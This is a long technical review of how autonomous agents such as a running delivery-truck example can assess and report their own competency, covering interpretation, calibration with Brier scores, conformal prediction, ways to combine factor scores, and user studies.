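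The designer could penalize roads known to have potholes, and that might help, but the truck still couldn't change its plan after a hard jolt, for example by going back for fresh boxes. To do that, it would need a state variable for damage and a transition model that predicts what causes it. The group's own example has this gap, since the 2025 paper lists the fraction of damaged doughnuts as one standard an evaluator might set.

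### Learning the trade-off from the user

For correctness, Israelsen and colleagues suggest starting from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features. For the truck, the features could be deliveries, captures and steps on the road, with nominal weights of 1000, −1000 and −100.

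If the dispatcher marks the long route on a map, the agent learns one inequality. Compared with the short route, the long one has on average 0.2 more deliveries, 0.2 fewer captures and 5.2 more steps. The dispatcher's weights must therefore satisfy

$$0.2\,w_{\text{delivery}}-0.2\,w_{\text{capture}}+5.2\,w_{\text{step}}\ge 0.$$

The truck's nominal weights give −120, so they don't fit. More choices add more inequalities but never single out one set of weights, because any set that fits still fits when every weight is doubled, and setting all the weights to zero satisfies every inequality.

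A correctness score could therefore measure how much the truck's policy loses according to the user's inferred rewards, and shouldn't measure the distance between two lists of weights. If the dispatcher's capture penalty is 2,000 points and the other weights are nominal, the short route is worth 120 points to the dispatcher and the long one 200, so the truck loses 80 points by choosing the short route.

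Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. They call a policy $\pi'$ aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, under the human's reward function $R$,

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $V_R^*$ is the best achievable value. In one version of the test, each question presents two possible runs, and the robot has to prefer the one the human prefers. The choice between the long and short routes could be such a question, and the truck would fail it. In one small grid world, two questions were enough to verify any rational robot.

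Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask which action the robot would take. The agent in FaMSeC is better placed than such a tester because it can access its own rewards and lacks only the human's.

Most people can't write their preferences down as weights, so the researchers also built tests from people's choices between pairs of runs. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the simulated human had answered. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%. Real users are probably less consistent than simulated ones, and a dispatcher would have to answer perhaps 50 comparisons to build the test. The same test would work for every truck in the fleet.

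Such a test naturally gives a pass or a fail. The share of questions passed would be a poor score, because the only question a truck fails could be about capture. The smallest $\epsilon$ at which the truck passes would be better, although it is measured in the user's reward points and would need rescaling.

Demonstrations can also leave a preference unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. The person always keeps the cup upright, but moves it past a laptop at widely varying distances. Either the laptop doesn't matter to this person, or keeping the cup upright took all their attention. The paper's robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them, names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations.

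Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, and the differences were small. Their demonstrations improved the reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale after the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. The experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether explanations help people teach. They tested the robot's ability to find the doubtful feature only with simulated people.

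A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), resolves the same doubts with targeted preference questions. Both methods start from a list of candidate features. So does the driver's test, whose authors call shared features their biggest assumption. All three therefore address correctness but assume coverage. The software that writes the questions would never ask the dispatcher about damage, because it can't distinguish two runs that differ only in damage.

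### When the instruction is ambiguous

Israelsen and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the interpretation factor could assess how well an agent with a natural-language interface maps the user's words to rewards. Many newer robots use a language model to turn an instruction into a plan, and several groups have tried to make these robots detect ambiguous instructions.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, call an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. They collected 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one not. "Pour the coffee into a mug" is ambiguous if there is a glass mug and a ceramic one. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on personal preference, and the robot should always ask. In most of the others, common sense should usually settle the matter, and unnecessary questions,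 such as whether to wash the salad, annoy the user. All the methods they tested performed poorly, but they used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The gate estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It combines ten sampled answers from a language model with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and calibrates the result on labelled examples. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, using costs the operator has set. These are some of Derner's default costs:

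| Action | Clear instruction | Ambiguous instruction | Unsafe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the dispatcher sends the truck to "the bakery" in a town with two bakeries, only one of which usually orders doughnuts. If the gate assigns a probability of 80% to the instruction being clear and 20% to it being ambiguous, the expected loss is $0.2\times5=1$ for executing, $0.8\times1=0.8$ for asking and 3.8 for refusing, so the truck should ask. It should execute only if the probability of "clear" is above 5/6.

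Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and tested it with three small language models. On new household instructions, the gate's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties and an agent with no gate. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The advantage carried over only partly to other settings. With the same fitted parameters, the gate's penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons in two new robot domains and in 10 of 18 on an outside benchmark, and it was never significantly higher.

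Agreement among the ten samples was not enough by itself. For two of the six model configurations, a gate that used only the samples never executed a clear instruction. The samples are often unanimous, so many instructions get the same probability. For example, if unanimous votes for "clear" are right only 80% of the time, the gate will trigger a clarifying question for all of those instructions.

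The calibrated probability of "clear" is probably the closest thing to a ready-made interpretation score, and the user only has to answer an occasional question. That question must be well chosen. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, note that people may give wrong or uncertain answers to hard questions, so their robot chooses questions partly for ease. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, have the language model look up the relevant objects in a structured description of the scene so that it can ask about the source of the ambiguity. Without such help, models may not ask at all, since large vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they can work out what a vague command refers to (*CLARA*, 2026).

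Ambiguity checks mostly address correctness, because they help the robot choose among readings it can already represent. They address coverage only when the instruction mentions something the robot lacks, and Derner's gate would class such an instruction as infeasible. The household robot in *CIRRA* (2026) treats an instruction as ambiguous if an action doesn't match exactly one of its known skills or has no location. "Deliver the doughnuts to the Main Street bakery" would pass such a check, but the truck could still crush the boxes.

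### Corrections that fit no available objective

People also reveal what they want when they intervene. Suppose the dispatcher keeps diverting the truck from the safe eight-step route to an equally safe ten-step route. No penalties for time and capture can make the longer route better, so the dispatcher either is making mistakes or cares about something the task leaves out.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, used this idea for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot first works out how the push changed the features it knows about, such as the height of a cup above the table. It then finds the gentlest push that would have caused the same change. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, or mostly sideways, they were probably trying to correct something else. The robot's estimate is

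$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $u_H$ is the real push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest equivalent and $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. For an arm with seven joints, squared efforts of 10 and 9 give 3.5, while 10 and 2 give 0.44. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and learns less from the correction when that probability is low.

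Twelve people then corrected the robot during household tasks. When the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's objectives, the robot that used $\hat\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people wanted than one that learned from every push. When the robot's objectives included the feature, the two robots performed about equally well.

The average of this probability over many corrections could serve as a rough coverage score. Users would only have to make the corrections they would make anyway. But the robot must already be working, so the score can't help a dispatcher decide on a first delivery. It also doesn't identify the missing feature.

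The method works less well as the robot's task becomes more complex. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extend the method to demonstrations and warn that a robot with many possible objectives can often explain an input fairly well with the wrong one. If the truck's task included distance from the river, and the ten-step route happened to run further from it, the software might infer that the dispatcher wants the truck kept away from the river. It would take more corrections, in varied places, to expose the mistake.

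### What would a coverage score look like?

The 2025 paper by Israelsen and colleagues lists some properties a coverage score should have. Adding a relevant state to the task should raise the score, and removing one should lower it. Two formulations that describe the task equally well should get the same score, for instance if one gives the truck's position as a junction number and the other as map coordinates. The paper also distinguishes between a task that can represent the user's goals and one that does. For example, if the truck's task records damage but has no penalty for it, the task could represent the goal of avoiding damage but doesn't.

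Israelsen and colleagues say they know of no technique that can answer these questions. They speculate that formal verification, learned representations or language models that ask users about their goals might eventually do so.

The closest attempt so far is FLEX, a system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). When a user complains, for example about coffee near a laptop, a language model checks whether the robot's current features can express the complaint. If they can't, it writes code for a new feature. It can also broaden a feature, such as from laptops to all electronics, and drop irrelevant ones. On a normalized scale where 1.00 is the highest possible reward, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 across seven simulated navigation problems, while a system that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

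The model judges one complaint at a time, answering yes or no, but a designer could extend this to a list. If the dispatcher cares about speed, capture, damage, noise and fuel, and the truck's task can express only the first two, the coverage is 2 out of 5. Adding a damage variable raises it to 3 out of 5, as the 2025 paper requires. Equivalent formulations may not score alike, though, because a language model's answer can depend on wording. Derner cites a benchmark in which the rate at which an agent acted varied by tens of percentage points between equivalent phrasings of a request.

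A stricter rule would avoid that problem by counting a concern as covered by the task only if any two runs with the same recorded states and actions must also match on that concern. Under this rule, speed and capture are covered, but damage isn't until the state includes it. Renaming the junctions doesn't change these results. To apply the rule, the designer would need a simulator or a log that records damage separately from the agent's own task.

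Neither version explains where the list comes from. A dispatcher may not think of damage until the first box is crushed. A language model could suggest concerns, but FLEX's developers found that it handles common preferences easily and fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. It would probably list potholes, but it would be much less likely to list the dispatcher's wish to keep the truck off a rival bakery's street. The developers' 12-person study doesn't test this weakness, because the participants corrected the robot towards preferences that the researchers had chosen.

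## How can five scores become one report?

A dispatcher who has to approve or cancel a delivery needs the factors in a form that supports a decision. FaMSeC calls this the combined report, $I_F$, but has no settled method for producing it. In 2025, Israelsen and colleagues wrote that $I_F$ "still remains largely notional" and that the right version depends on the task and the summary's purpose.

A simple report could list all the relevant scores. Another could give only the worst score, because a shortfall in one factor can dominate the assessment even when the others look good.

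Israelsen and colleagues chose the list for simplicity in 2018, but the single total score they described fits the worst-score version better. A total of −1 meant that some aspect of the job was completely outside the agent's competence, and +1 meant that every aspect was well inside it. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* combines the two by showing the user a total first and letting them look at the separate factors if necessary.

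### Scores that depend on other scores

Any method of combining the factors has to account for how some depend on others. A wrong model distorts both solver quality and expected outcome, and expected outcome also depends on the planner, because the simulated truck follows its policy. These dependencies are one-way, so a poor expected outcome doesn't make the planner's score less reliable, and a poor planner doesn't make the map wrong.

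Israelsen and colleagues give an example on the easiest of their three road networks, where a finished policy has a positive expected outcome. They simulated a policy from a solver that had not converged, meaning it stopped before its calculations settled. Every run earned less than zero, so the expected outcome was −1.

The hardest network also scored −1, even with an optimal policy. A dispatcher who sees only the expected outcome can't distinguish these two cases, and so can't tell whether to cancel, as on the hardest network, or give the planner more time, as on the easiest.

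Israelsen and colleagues conclude that expected outcome can be trusted only when solver quality is good. This is slightly too strong, since they also call the −1 a correct assessment of the predicted outcome. If the model is right, a truck that follows the unfinished policy will fall short, but that doesn't mean the job is hard.

They also see the one-way dependence as a built-in check, because a high expected outcome is suspect if solver quality or model validity is low. But they warn that the check gives limited protection, since most of the data behind all the scores come from the agent's own version of the task.

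Sometimes the report needs fewer than five scores. Solver quality is irrelevant if the agent can compute an exact optimal policy, and it may merge with model validity if the agent has to learn some of the transition probabilities as it goes.

### Taking the worst score

The worst-score rule can pick the wrong factor when the scores are on different scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has an expected outcome of 0.3 and a solver quality of 0.9. The rule picks expected outcome as the weak point because 0.3 is the lower number. But expected outcome runs from −1 to 1, and 0.3 counts as "good" in the phrases that the robots used in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Solver quality runs from 0 to 2, and 0.9 means that the planner is a little worse than the trusted solver. Subtracting 1 from solver quality centres both scales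 on zero and makes solver quality the lower score, at −0.1.

In 2018 the group said that the scores can use different scales as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence. That is enough if the report only lists the scores, but not if a rule has to compare one score with another.

Even after centring, equal scores on two factors don't mean equal confidence. An expected outcome of −0.1 means that the average result falls short of the evaluator's requirement, which is a good reason to cancel. A centred solver quality of −0.1 is much less serious. If both planners' rewards have a standard deviation of 200 points, the training rewards span 4,000 points, and the trusted solver averages 500, then the truck's planner averages about 370. That is about 130 points less than the trusted solver, but still well above break-even.

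A score of zero also means only just meeting the requirement for expected outcome, but about the best possible result for centred solver quality if the reference planner is optimal. The worst of the centred scores would then almost never be above zero, even for a perfect planner on a trivially easy job.

The rule also fails on the group's own example. An expected outcome of −1 is the lowest possible score, while centred solver quality can approach −1 but never reach it. The worst score reported for the unfinished policy would therefore always be the expected outcome, and readers would think the job was hard. The rule also causes problems for new trucks. Past performance is scored lower by default on a first delivery, so the worst score could reflect only an empty log.

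Israelsen and colleagues allow for a different rule that takes the asymmetry into account, but they don't specify one.

### Averaging and multiplying

An average uses all the scores, but it can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a designer has somehow put all five factors on a common scale from −1 to 1. Four of them score 0.9, but interpretation scores −1 because the software has chosen the wrong town. The average is

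$$\frac{4\times0.9-1}{5}=0.52,$$

which is in the "good" band. A truck that scores 0.5 on everything would get a slightly lower average, although it is at least going to the right place.

Multiplying the scores seems to solve this, since one score near zero pulls the whole product down. The scores must first be converted to a scale from 0 to 1, because on the original scale two bad scores of −0.8 would multiply to a good score of 0.64. More seriously, multiplying the scores as if they were chances of success assumes that they are independent.

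Multiplying the scores can count the same weakness twice. Suppose a good planner would succeed on 90% of runs, but the truck's weaker planner succeeds on 60%. The expected-outcome simulations already use the weaker planner, so the 60% includes its faults. If a designer also gives the planner a score of two-thirds, because it achieves two-thirds of the good planner's success rate, and multiplies the two scores, the result is 40%. An outdated map could similarly lower both model validity and past performance.

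### Withholding scores that have lost their basis

A gated report would order its checks by how the factors depend on one another. The agent would check interpretation first, then model validity, then solver quality, and would present the expected outcome only if those three scores met minimums set by the evaluator. Each factor would have its own minimum, so nobody would have to decide whether 0.9 on one scale is better than 0.3 on another.

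The unfinished policy suggests one change to this design. When the planner fails its check, the expected outcome is still a useful forecast of what will happen if the truck leaves now, so the agent should relabel the score and not hide it. When the model fails, the forecast has lost its basis and the agent should withhold it. For the three later steps, the report might look like this:

| Model validity | Solver quality | What the dispatcher sees |
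|---|---|---|
| Fails | Any | The model does not match these roads; no forecast |
| Passes | Fails | Forecast for the current plan only; a better plan may exist |
| Passes | Passes | Forecast for the job |
| Not assessed | Passes | Forecast, on the assumption that the model is right |

Past performance doesn't fit neatly into this sequence, because it measures all the parts at once. It would be more useful shown next to the forecast. If the agent predicts success on a job where similar trucks keep failing, the disagreement is a warning.

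The "not assessed" row would probably be the most common for now, because a truck on a new network has no log. A strict gate would never let such a truck present a forecast, while a gate that counted a missing score as a pass would give false assurance.

Fixed minimums also create sharp boundaries. If the minimum for solver quality is 0.8, planners that score 0.79 and 0.81 get different reports although their quality is nearly the same. Showing the score next to the verdict would help.

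### Folding everything into one prediction

The opposite approach is to give the dispatcher a single probability of success that already allows for a faulty model or planner. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the truck's map is current. The truck succeeds in 95% of runs if it is and in 40% if it isn't. The overall chance of success is

$$0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.4=0.785.$$

This calculation uses the chance of success *given* each state of the map, so unlike multiplying the separate scores, it doesn't assume independence. However, the 70% and the 40% are hard to find.

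Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, learn from complete runs of a fixed policy, which avoids the need to estimate such numbers. The user chooses a target range for the task's total reward. At every step, the agent estimates the probability that the final total will land in that range and alerts the user if the probability drops below an agreed level, such as 0.99. They call this an "autonomy contract".

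The method has three stages:

1. Use one set of past runs to train a predictor. Given the current state $x$, it estimates the probability $\hat F(y\mid x)$ that the final total will be at most $y$.
2. Take a second set of $n$ runs that the predictor has not seen. For each one, record $\alpha_i$, the probability that the predictor gave to a total no higher than the real one.
3. Use these values to correct new predictions:

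$$F^{cal}(y\mid x)=\frac{\text{number of }\alpha_i\text{ below }\hat F(y\mid x)}{n+1}+\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

Suppose the predictor gives a delivery a 10% chance of ending below zero. If its probabilities were accurate, about 250 of 2,500 past runs would have $\alpha_i$ below 0.1. If 500 do, low totals are twice as common as predicted, and the corrected chance is 20%. The probability of landing in the target range is the corrected chance of ending below the top of the range minus the corrected chance of ending below the bottom.

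This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out cases to correct a predictor without assuming a particular distribution for its errors. Guyer and Dietterich prove that the corrected probabilities are accurate on average to within $1/(2n+2)$, which is 0.0002 for $n = 2{,}500$ runs. The proof requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of conditions. The guarantee also covers only the average over all runs, so the probabilities could still be too high on narrow roads and too low on wide ones.

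They tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft 2, and on a simulated river network where an agent removes invasive tamarisk trees and plants native species. Each experiment used 2,500 runs for training, 2,500 for the correction and 5,000 for testing. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.013 in StarCraft and 0.004 on the river. They didn't compare these results with the uncorrected predictor's, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed.

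A weak planner doesn't need its own score here, because the training runs already include the effects of its mistakes. They also include the effects of errors in the truck's model, but only if the runs are real deliveries. If the runs come from the truck's own simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. It would be hard for a new fleet to complete thousands of real deliveries without changing its policy. The method also can't correct a misunderstood command. If the reward leaves out damage to the doughnuts, the probabilities will be well calibrated, but for the wrong goal.

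Even when the probability is right, the user doesn't find out why it is low. On the river, some forecasts jumped suddenly mid-run. Guyer and Dietterich traced the jumps to the natural death of native plants, which slightly changed the total reward when it was already close to the edge of the target range. A conservation manager would have seen the jumps without knowing what caused them.

They suggest that a user who gets an alert might send reinforcements or ask for a bigger budget. Those are sensible remedies for a hard job but may do little for a bad planner or an outdated model. A truck with a 60% chance of success might need a later deadline, more computing time or a new map, and the 60% doesn't help the dispatcher choose. Israelsen and colleagues make the related objection that the method doesn't rate the planner against a competency standard.

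A dispatcher who can only approve or cancel a job may need only a well-calibrated probability, but someone who can also change the job or repair the software needs the separate scores as well.

### Using one score to update another

The group has implemented one combination of factors, model validity and expected outcome, for use during a mission. Conlon and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and tested a fuller version on a wheeled robot in 2024. The robot runs a check of its model that takes little computation, and uses the result to decide when to repeat the more demanding calculation of expected outcome. The method doesn't merge the two factors into one number.

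Before it sets off, the robot runs ten simulations of the trip, reports the expected outcome and stores the positions it predicts for each moment. Once a second, it compares its real position with these predictions. It computes a surprise index for each of its three coordinates and takes the lowest as its model quality score. If the score falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the trip from its current position, including any obstacles it has discovered. It then reports a new expected outcome and replaces the stored predictions.

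The first tests checked whether the model score responds to surprises. Each condition had 20 runs, both in simulation and with the real robot. In simulation, the rough ground was a patch that slowed the robot and disturbed its speed, and a wall blocked the path. The real robot faced sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box blocking the path.

| Condition | Mean model score, simulation | Mean model score, real robot |
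|---|---|---|
| Model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is right in both settings, although the real sandbags lowered the score much less than the simulated patch. The scores in the top row are oddly high. If the predicted spread were correct, the index for each coordinate would average about 0.5, and the lowest of three would average no more than that. The predicted spread was therefore probably too wide, which would make the check slower to detect small errors.

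The researchers then tried seven thresholds, from 0 to 1, on a simulated course with a rough patch followed by a wall. A threshold of 0 never triggers a new assessment, while a threshold of 1 triggers one almost constantly. They measured error by comparing the robot's latest expected outcome with one recomputed at every step. Higher thresholds reduced the error (correlation of −0.75) but increased the share of the task spent on self-assessment (correlation of 0.86).

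Each model check took 0.003 seconds on average, while each new outcome assessment took 46 seconds. The robot had 60 seconds to finish its drive, and the researchers had to leave assessment time out of that limit. They suggest that a rover on Mars could use a high threshold to catch surprises early, while a food delivery robot might use a low one to avoid needless delays.

The "error" in this test measures how out of date a score is. It doesn't measure whether the robot's forecasts were right, because the comparison score came from the same simulator.

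Finally, the researchers ran ten demonstrations with the real robot, with the paper's first author as supervisor. They used a threshold of 0.05 and put a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped and fell behind its predicted position, and the low model score triggered a new assessment. The robot reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal, so the supervisor steered it around the box with a game controller. After another assessment, it reported "very good confidence" and drove the rest of the way by itself. The demonstrations show that the system works from end to end, but they don't test whether it helps other people, because the supervisor had helped design it.

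The design is consistent with the one-way dependence, since the robot replaces a forecast when it finds evidence against the model behind it. But the new forecast is better only if the robot has also corrected the model. In the threshold tests, the robot's sensor could detect both the rough patch and the wall, and in the live tests the box carried printed tags for the camera to recognize.

A truck on an icy road might detect that it keeps falling behind but be unable to sense the ice. It would then spend 46 seconds simulating the rest of the trip on dry roads and report a new score that is just as wrong. The demonstration's display showed the model score next to the expected outcome, which would give the supervisor some warning. But each reassessment restarts the predictions from the truck's current position, so the model score would recover until the truck fell behind again.

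## Do the scores match what the agent achieves, and do they help the people who use them?

The event-triggered tests measured how out of date a robot's forecast had become, but not whether it was right when it was made. Checking that requires letting the robot attempt the task and comparing the result with the forecast.

An agent can rate itself accurately and still be incompetent. If a truck forecasts a 10% chance of success and fails nine times in ten, its score is accurate, but a dispatcher still shouldn't send it. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency. They compare an overconfident agent to people who do a job badly while projecting great confidence, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect.

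A score can also be accurate and still be no help to the person reading it. Suppose a dispatcher earns 1 point for a successful delivery, loses 4 for a capture and loses a quarter of a point for cancelling. If the chance of success is $p$, approving the job is worth

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4$$

points on average, which beats cancelling when $p$ is above 75%. If every job has a chance of success between 80% and 95%, the dispatcher should approve them all, and even perfect forecasts won't change a single decision. Forecasts are only useful here if some jobs fall below 75% and the dispatcher can't already pick them out from the map.

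### Scoring a forecast

The group checks accuracy with the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950. For $N$ forecasts, it is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{(f_1-o_1)^2+(f_2-o_2)^2+\cdots+(f_N-o_N)^2}{N}.$$

Each $f$ is the chance of success that the agent forecast for a job, and the matching $o$ is 1 if the job succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose one truck forecasts 10% on every job and succeeds on 10 jobs out of 100. Its score is

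$$\frac{10\times0.9^2+90\times0.1^2}{100}=0.09.$$

A better truck succeeds on 90 jobs out of 100 but forecasts only a 60% chance of success each time. Its score is $(90\times0.4^2+10\times0.6^2)/100=0.18$, which is twice as bad as the first truck's, although it delivers nine times as many loads.

An agent gets the lowest average Brier penalty by forecasting its true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. But an agent can also get a good score by behaving predictably. For example, a truck that never leaves the depot gets a perfect score if it always forecasts a zero chance of success.

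In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to assess forecasting agents. If $\bar o$ is the overall success rate, the split is

$$\text{Brier}=\bar o(1-\bar o)+\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}.$$

The uncertainty term, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, depends only on how often the agent succeeds. It is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time and much smaller for one that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, measures how far the forecasts are from the success rates of the jobs that received them. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between jobs with different forecasts.

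The truck that always forecasts 10% has no calibration error, but it also has no resolution, so its forecasts don't help in choosing between jobs. A second truck correctly forecasts 80% on half its jobs and 20% on the rest. Its score is $0.25+0-0.09=0.16$, which is worse than the first truck's 0.09. But the dispatcher who needs a 75% chance could use the second truck's forecasts to approve the 80% jobs and cancel the others. Brier scores are therefore only comparable on the same set of jobs.

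### Forecasts from learned models

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, tested forecasts from a world model learned from random actions. The model is a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network with a memory that can generate varied futures from the same starting point. Given one real observation, it simulates many complete runs under the agent's policy and counts how many succeed.

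They compared it with two simpler models. One is a probabilistic network without memory, which predicts a bell curve for the next state at each step. The other is a deterministic network with memory, which predicts only one future.

In the CartPole task, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. In the Pusher task, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target. The researchers made both tasks harder by adding noise to the actions, and made one version of Pusher harder by varying the arm's strength between 50% and 100% without telling the model. These are the Brier scores:

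| Task | Recurrent VAE | Probabilistic network | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The VAE had the lowest Brier score every time. The deterministic network forecasts only 0 or 1, so its Brier score is the share of forecasts it got wrong. On noisy CartPole that share was 48.5%, about the same as guessing by coin toss. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 there, better than both of the simpler models.

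Always forecasting the task's overall success rate would be a more demanding baseline. On a task with a success rate of 10% or 90%, it would score 0.09, close to the VAE's 0.084 on Pusher without noise. The researchers' tables don't include success rates, so it's hard to tell how much of the VAE's advantage would remain against this baseline. Their calibration plot for Pusher is more reassuring, because the VAE's forecasts followed the observed success rates more closely than the other models' did, though not perfectly.

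This model accounted for randomness in the world, but not for gaps in its own training. In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) tried to account for both. They trained several networks on the same data and treated disagreement between them as a sign of the uncertainty that the data left. A VAE then learned the remaining randomness from the differences between real runs and the networks' predictions. This order is meant to prevent double counting, because a noise model trained in the ordinary way can include the effects of sparse data in its estimate of randomness.

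They tested the method on Pusher and a simulated drone, and compared it with the probabilistic network and the 2022 type of VAE. The new model's simulated paths matched the real ones most closely, whether the networks' uncertainty about the world was low or high. In FaMSeC, an expected outcome score could therefore already reflect some of the doubt that model validity is supposed to measure.

The group has also worked with more realistic missions. *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon and colleagues, 2022) used a learned world model. According to Draper, the laboratory that collaborated with Colorado on the work, a simulated drone had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. Before the flight, the drone reported its competence in terms of outcomes such as detections and data collected.

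In a 2025 study, Conlon and colleagues gave a learning-based aircraft a surveillance mission with several targets and scored it using generalized outcome assessment. The score reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered to the mission. This is weaker than showing that the score was well calibrated, because a score can fall whenever a mission gets harder and still be too high on every mission.

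### What the accuracy tests cover

All four of these papers deal only with expected outcome. The two by Acharya and colleagues also test probabilities of success, but a FaMSeC score is usually not a probability of success. The "steady job" and the "long shot" both had an expected outcome of 1/3, but their chances of success were 99% and 10%, so no rule could convert the score to the right probability for both. The score converts directly, as $p=(1+I_O)/2$, only when the outcomes are simply success or failure.

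For solver quality, the closest thing to an accuracy test is a plot by Israelsen and colleagues of 341 road networks, in which deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. To their credit, they made the plot only after settling the formulas. But each delivery was a single random draw from the same simulated rewards that had produced the scores. Because the simulator served as both the model and the world, this test could not reveal an overconfident model.

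A better test would be to run the trusted solver on new networks and check how often its rewards match the surrogate's predictions. Israelsen and colleagues suggest adapting the Brier score to solver quality and model validity where suitable data exist, but leave this for future work.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded some of this research, set a broader standard. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked researchers to measure four things, which Israelsen and colleagues list:

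| Criterion | Question | Do these tests address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment capture every influence on competence? | No |
| Correctness | Is the effect of each influence known? | Partly, where researchers change a condition and check the score |
| Fidelity | Are the predicted levels of competence accurate? | Yes, for expected outcome |
| Reliability | Does the agent maintain the level it stated? | No |

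(Coverage and correctness here concern influences on performance, unlike in the interpretation factor.)

The arm with hidden strength shows why fidelity doesn't guarantee coverage. The VAE had its best Brier score, 0.060, on that task, even though its inputs didn't indicate that the strength varied. It had trained on runs with strengths from 50% to 100%, so it could learn the typical effect. If a worn motor later reduced the strength to 30%, the forecasts could become badly wrong, and the earlier Brier score wouldn't reflect the change.

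### Do people make better decisions?

The group's main human study used the delivery truck problem. Israelsen recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them 40 deliveries to approve or cancel. Everyone saw a map with the truck, the gang and the goal. Some also saw a report of expected outcome, some saw a report of solver quality, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The reports used phrases instead of numbers.

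Participants earned money for successful deliveries, with a heavy penalty for each capture and a light one for each cancellation, much like the dispatcher's points in the earlier example. Nobody could do well by approving or cancelling every delivery, so the study tests fairly directly whether the scores are useful.

Two published summaries describe the results differently. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, the presence of "either/both" factors had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker positive effect on their reported trust, and a negligible effect on how long they took to decide. The 2025 paper by Israelsen and colleagues instead highlights the participants who saw both reports, who completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust.

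The two summaries could both be true, since one report could be better than none and two could be better still. But only the 2025 version implies that the second report added anything, and neither gives the average for each group. Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis, which both summaries cite for the study, is the place to look for a breakdown by group.

There is little reason to expect a solver quality score to help with this decision when participants already have the expected outcome score. They could only approve or cancel, and the outcome score already includes the effects of a weak planner. If it is accurate, solver quality should add nothing to the choice.

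If the second report did help, it may be because the first left out something relevant. A phrase such as "good confidence" can describe very different risks.

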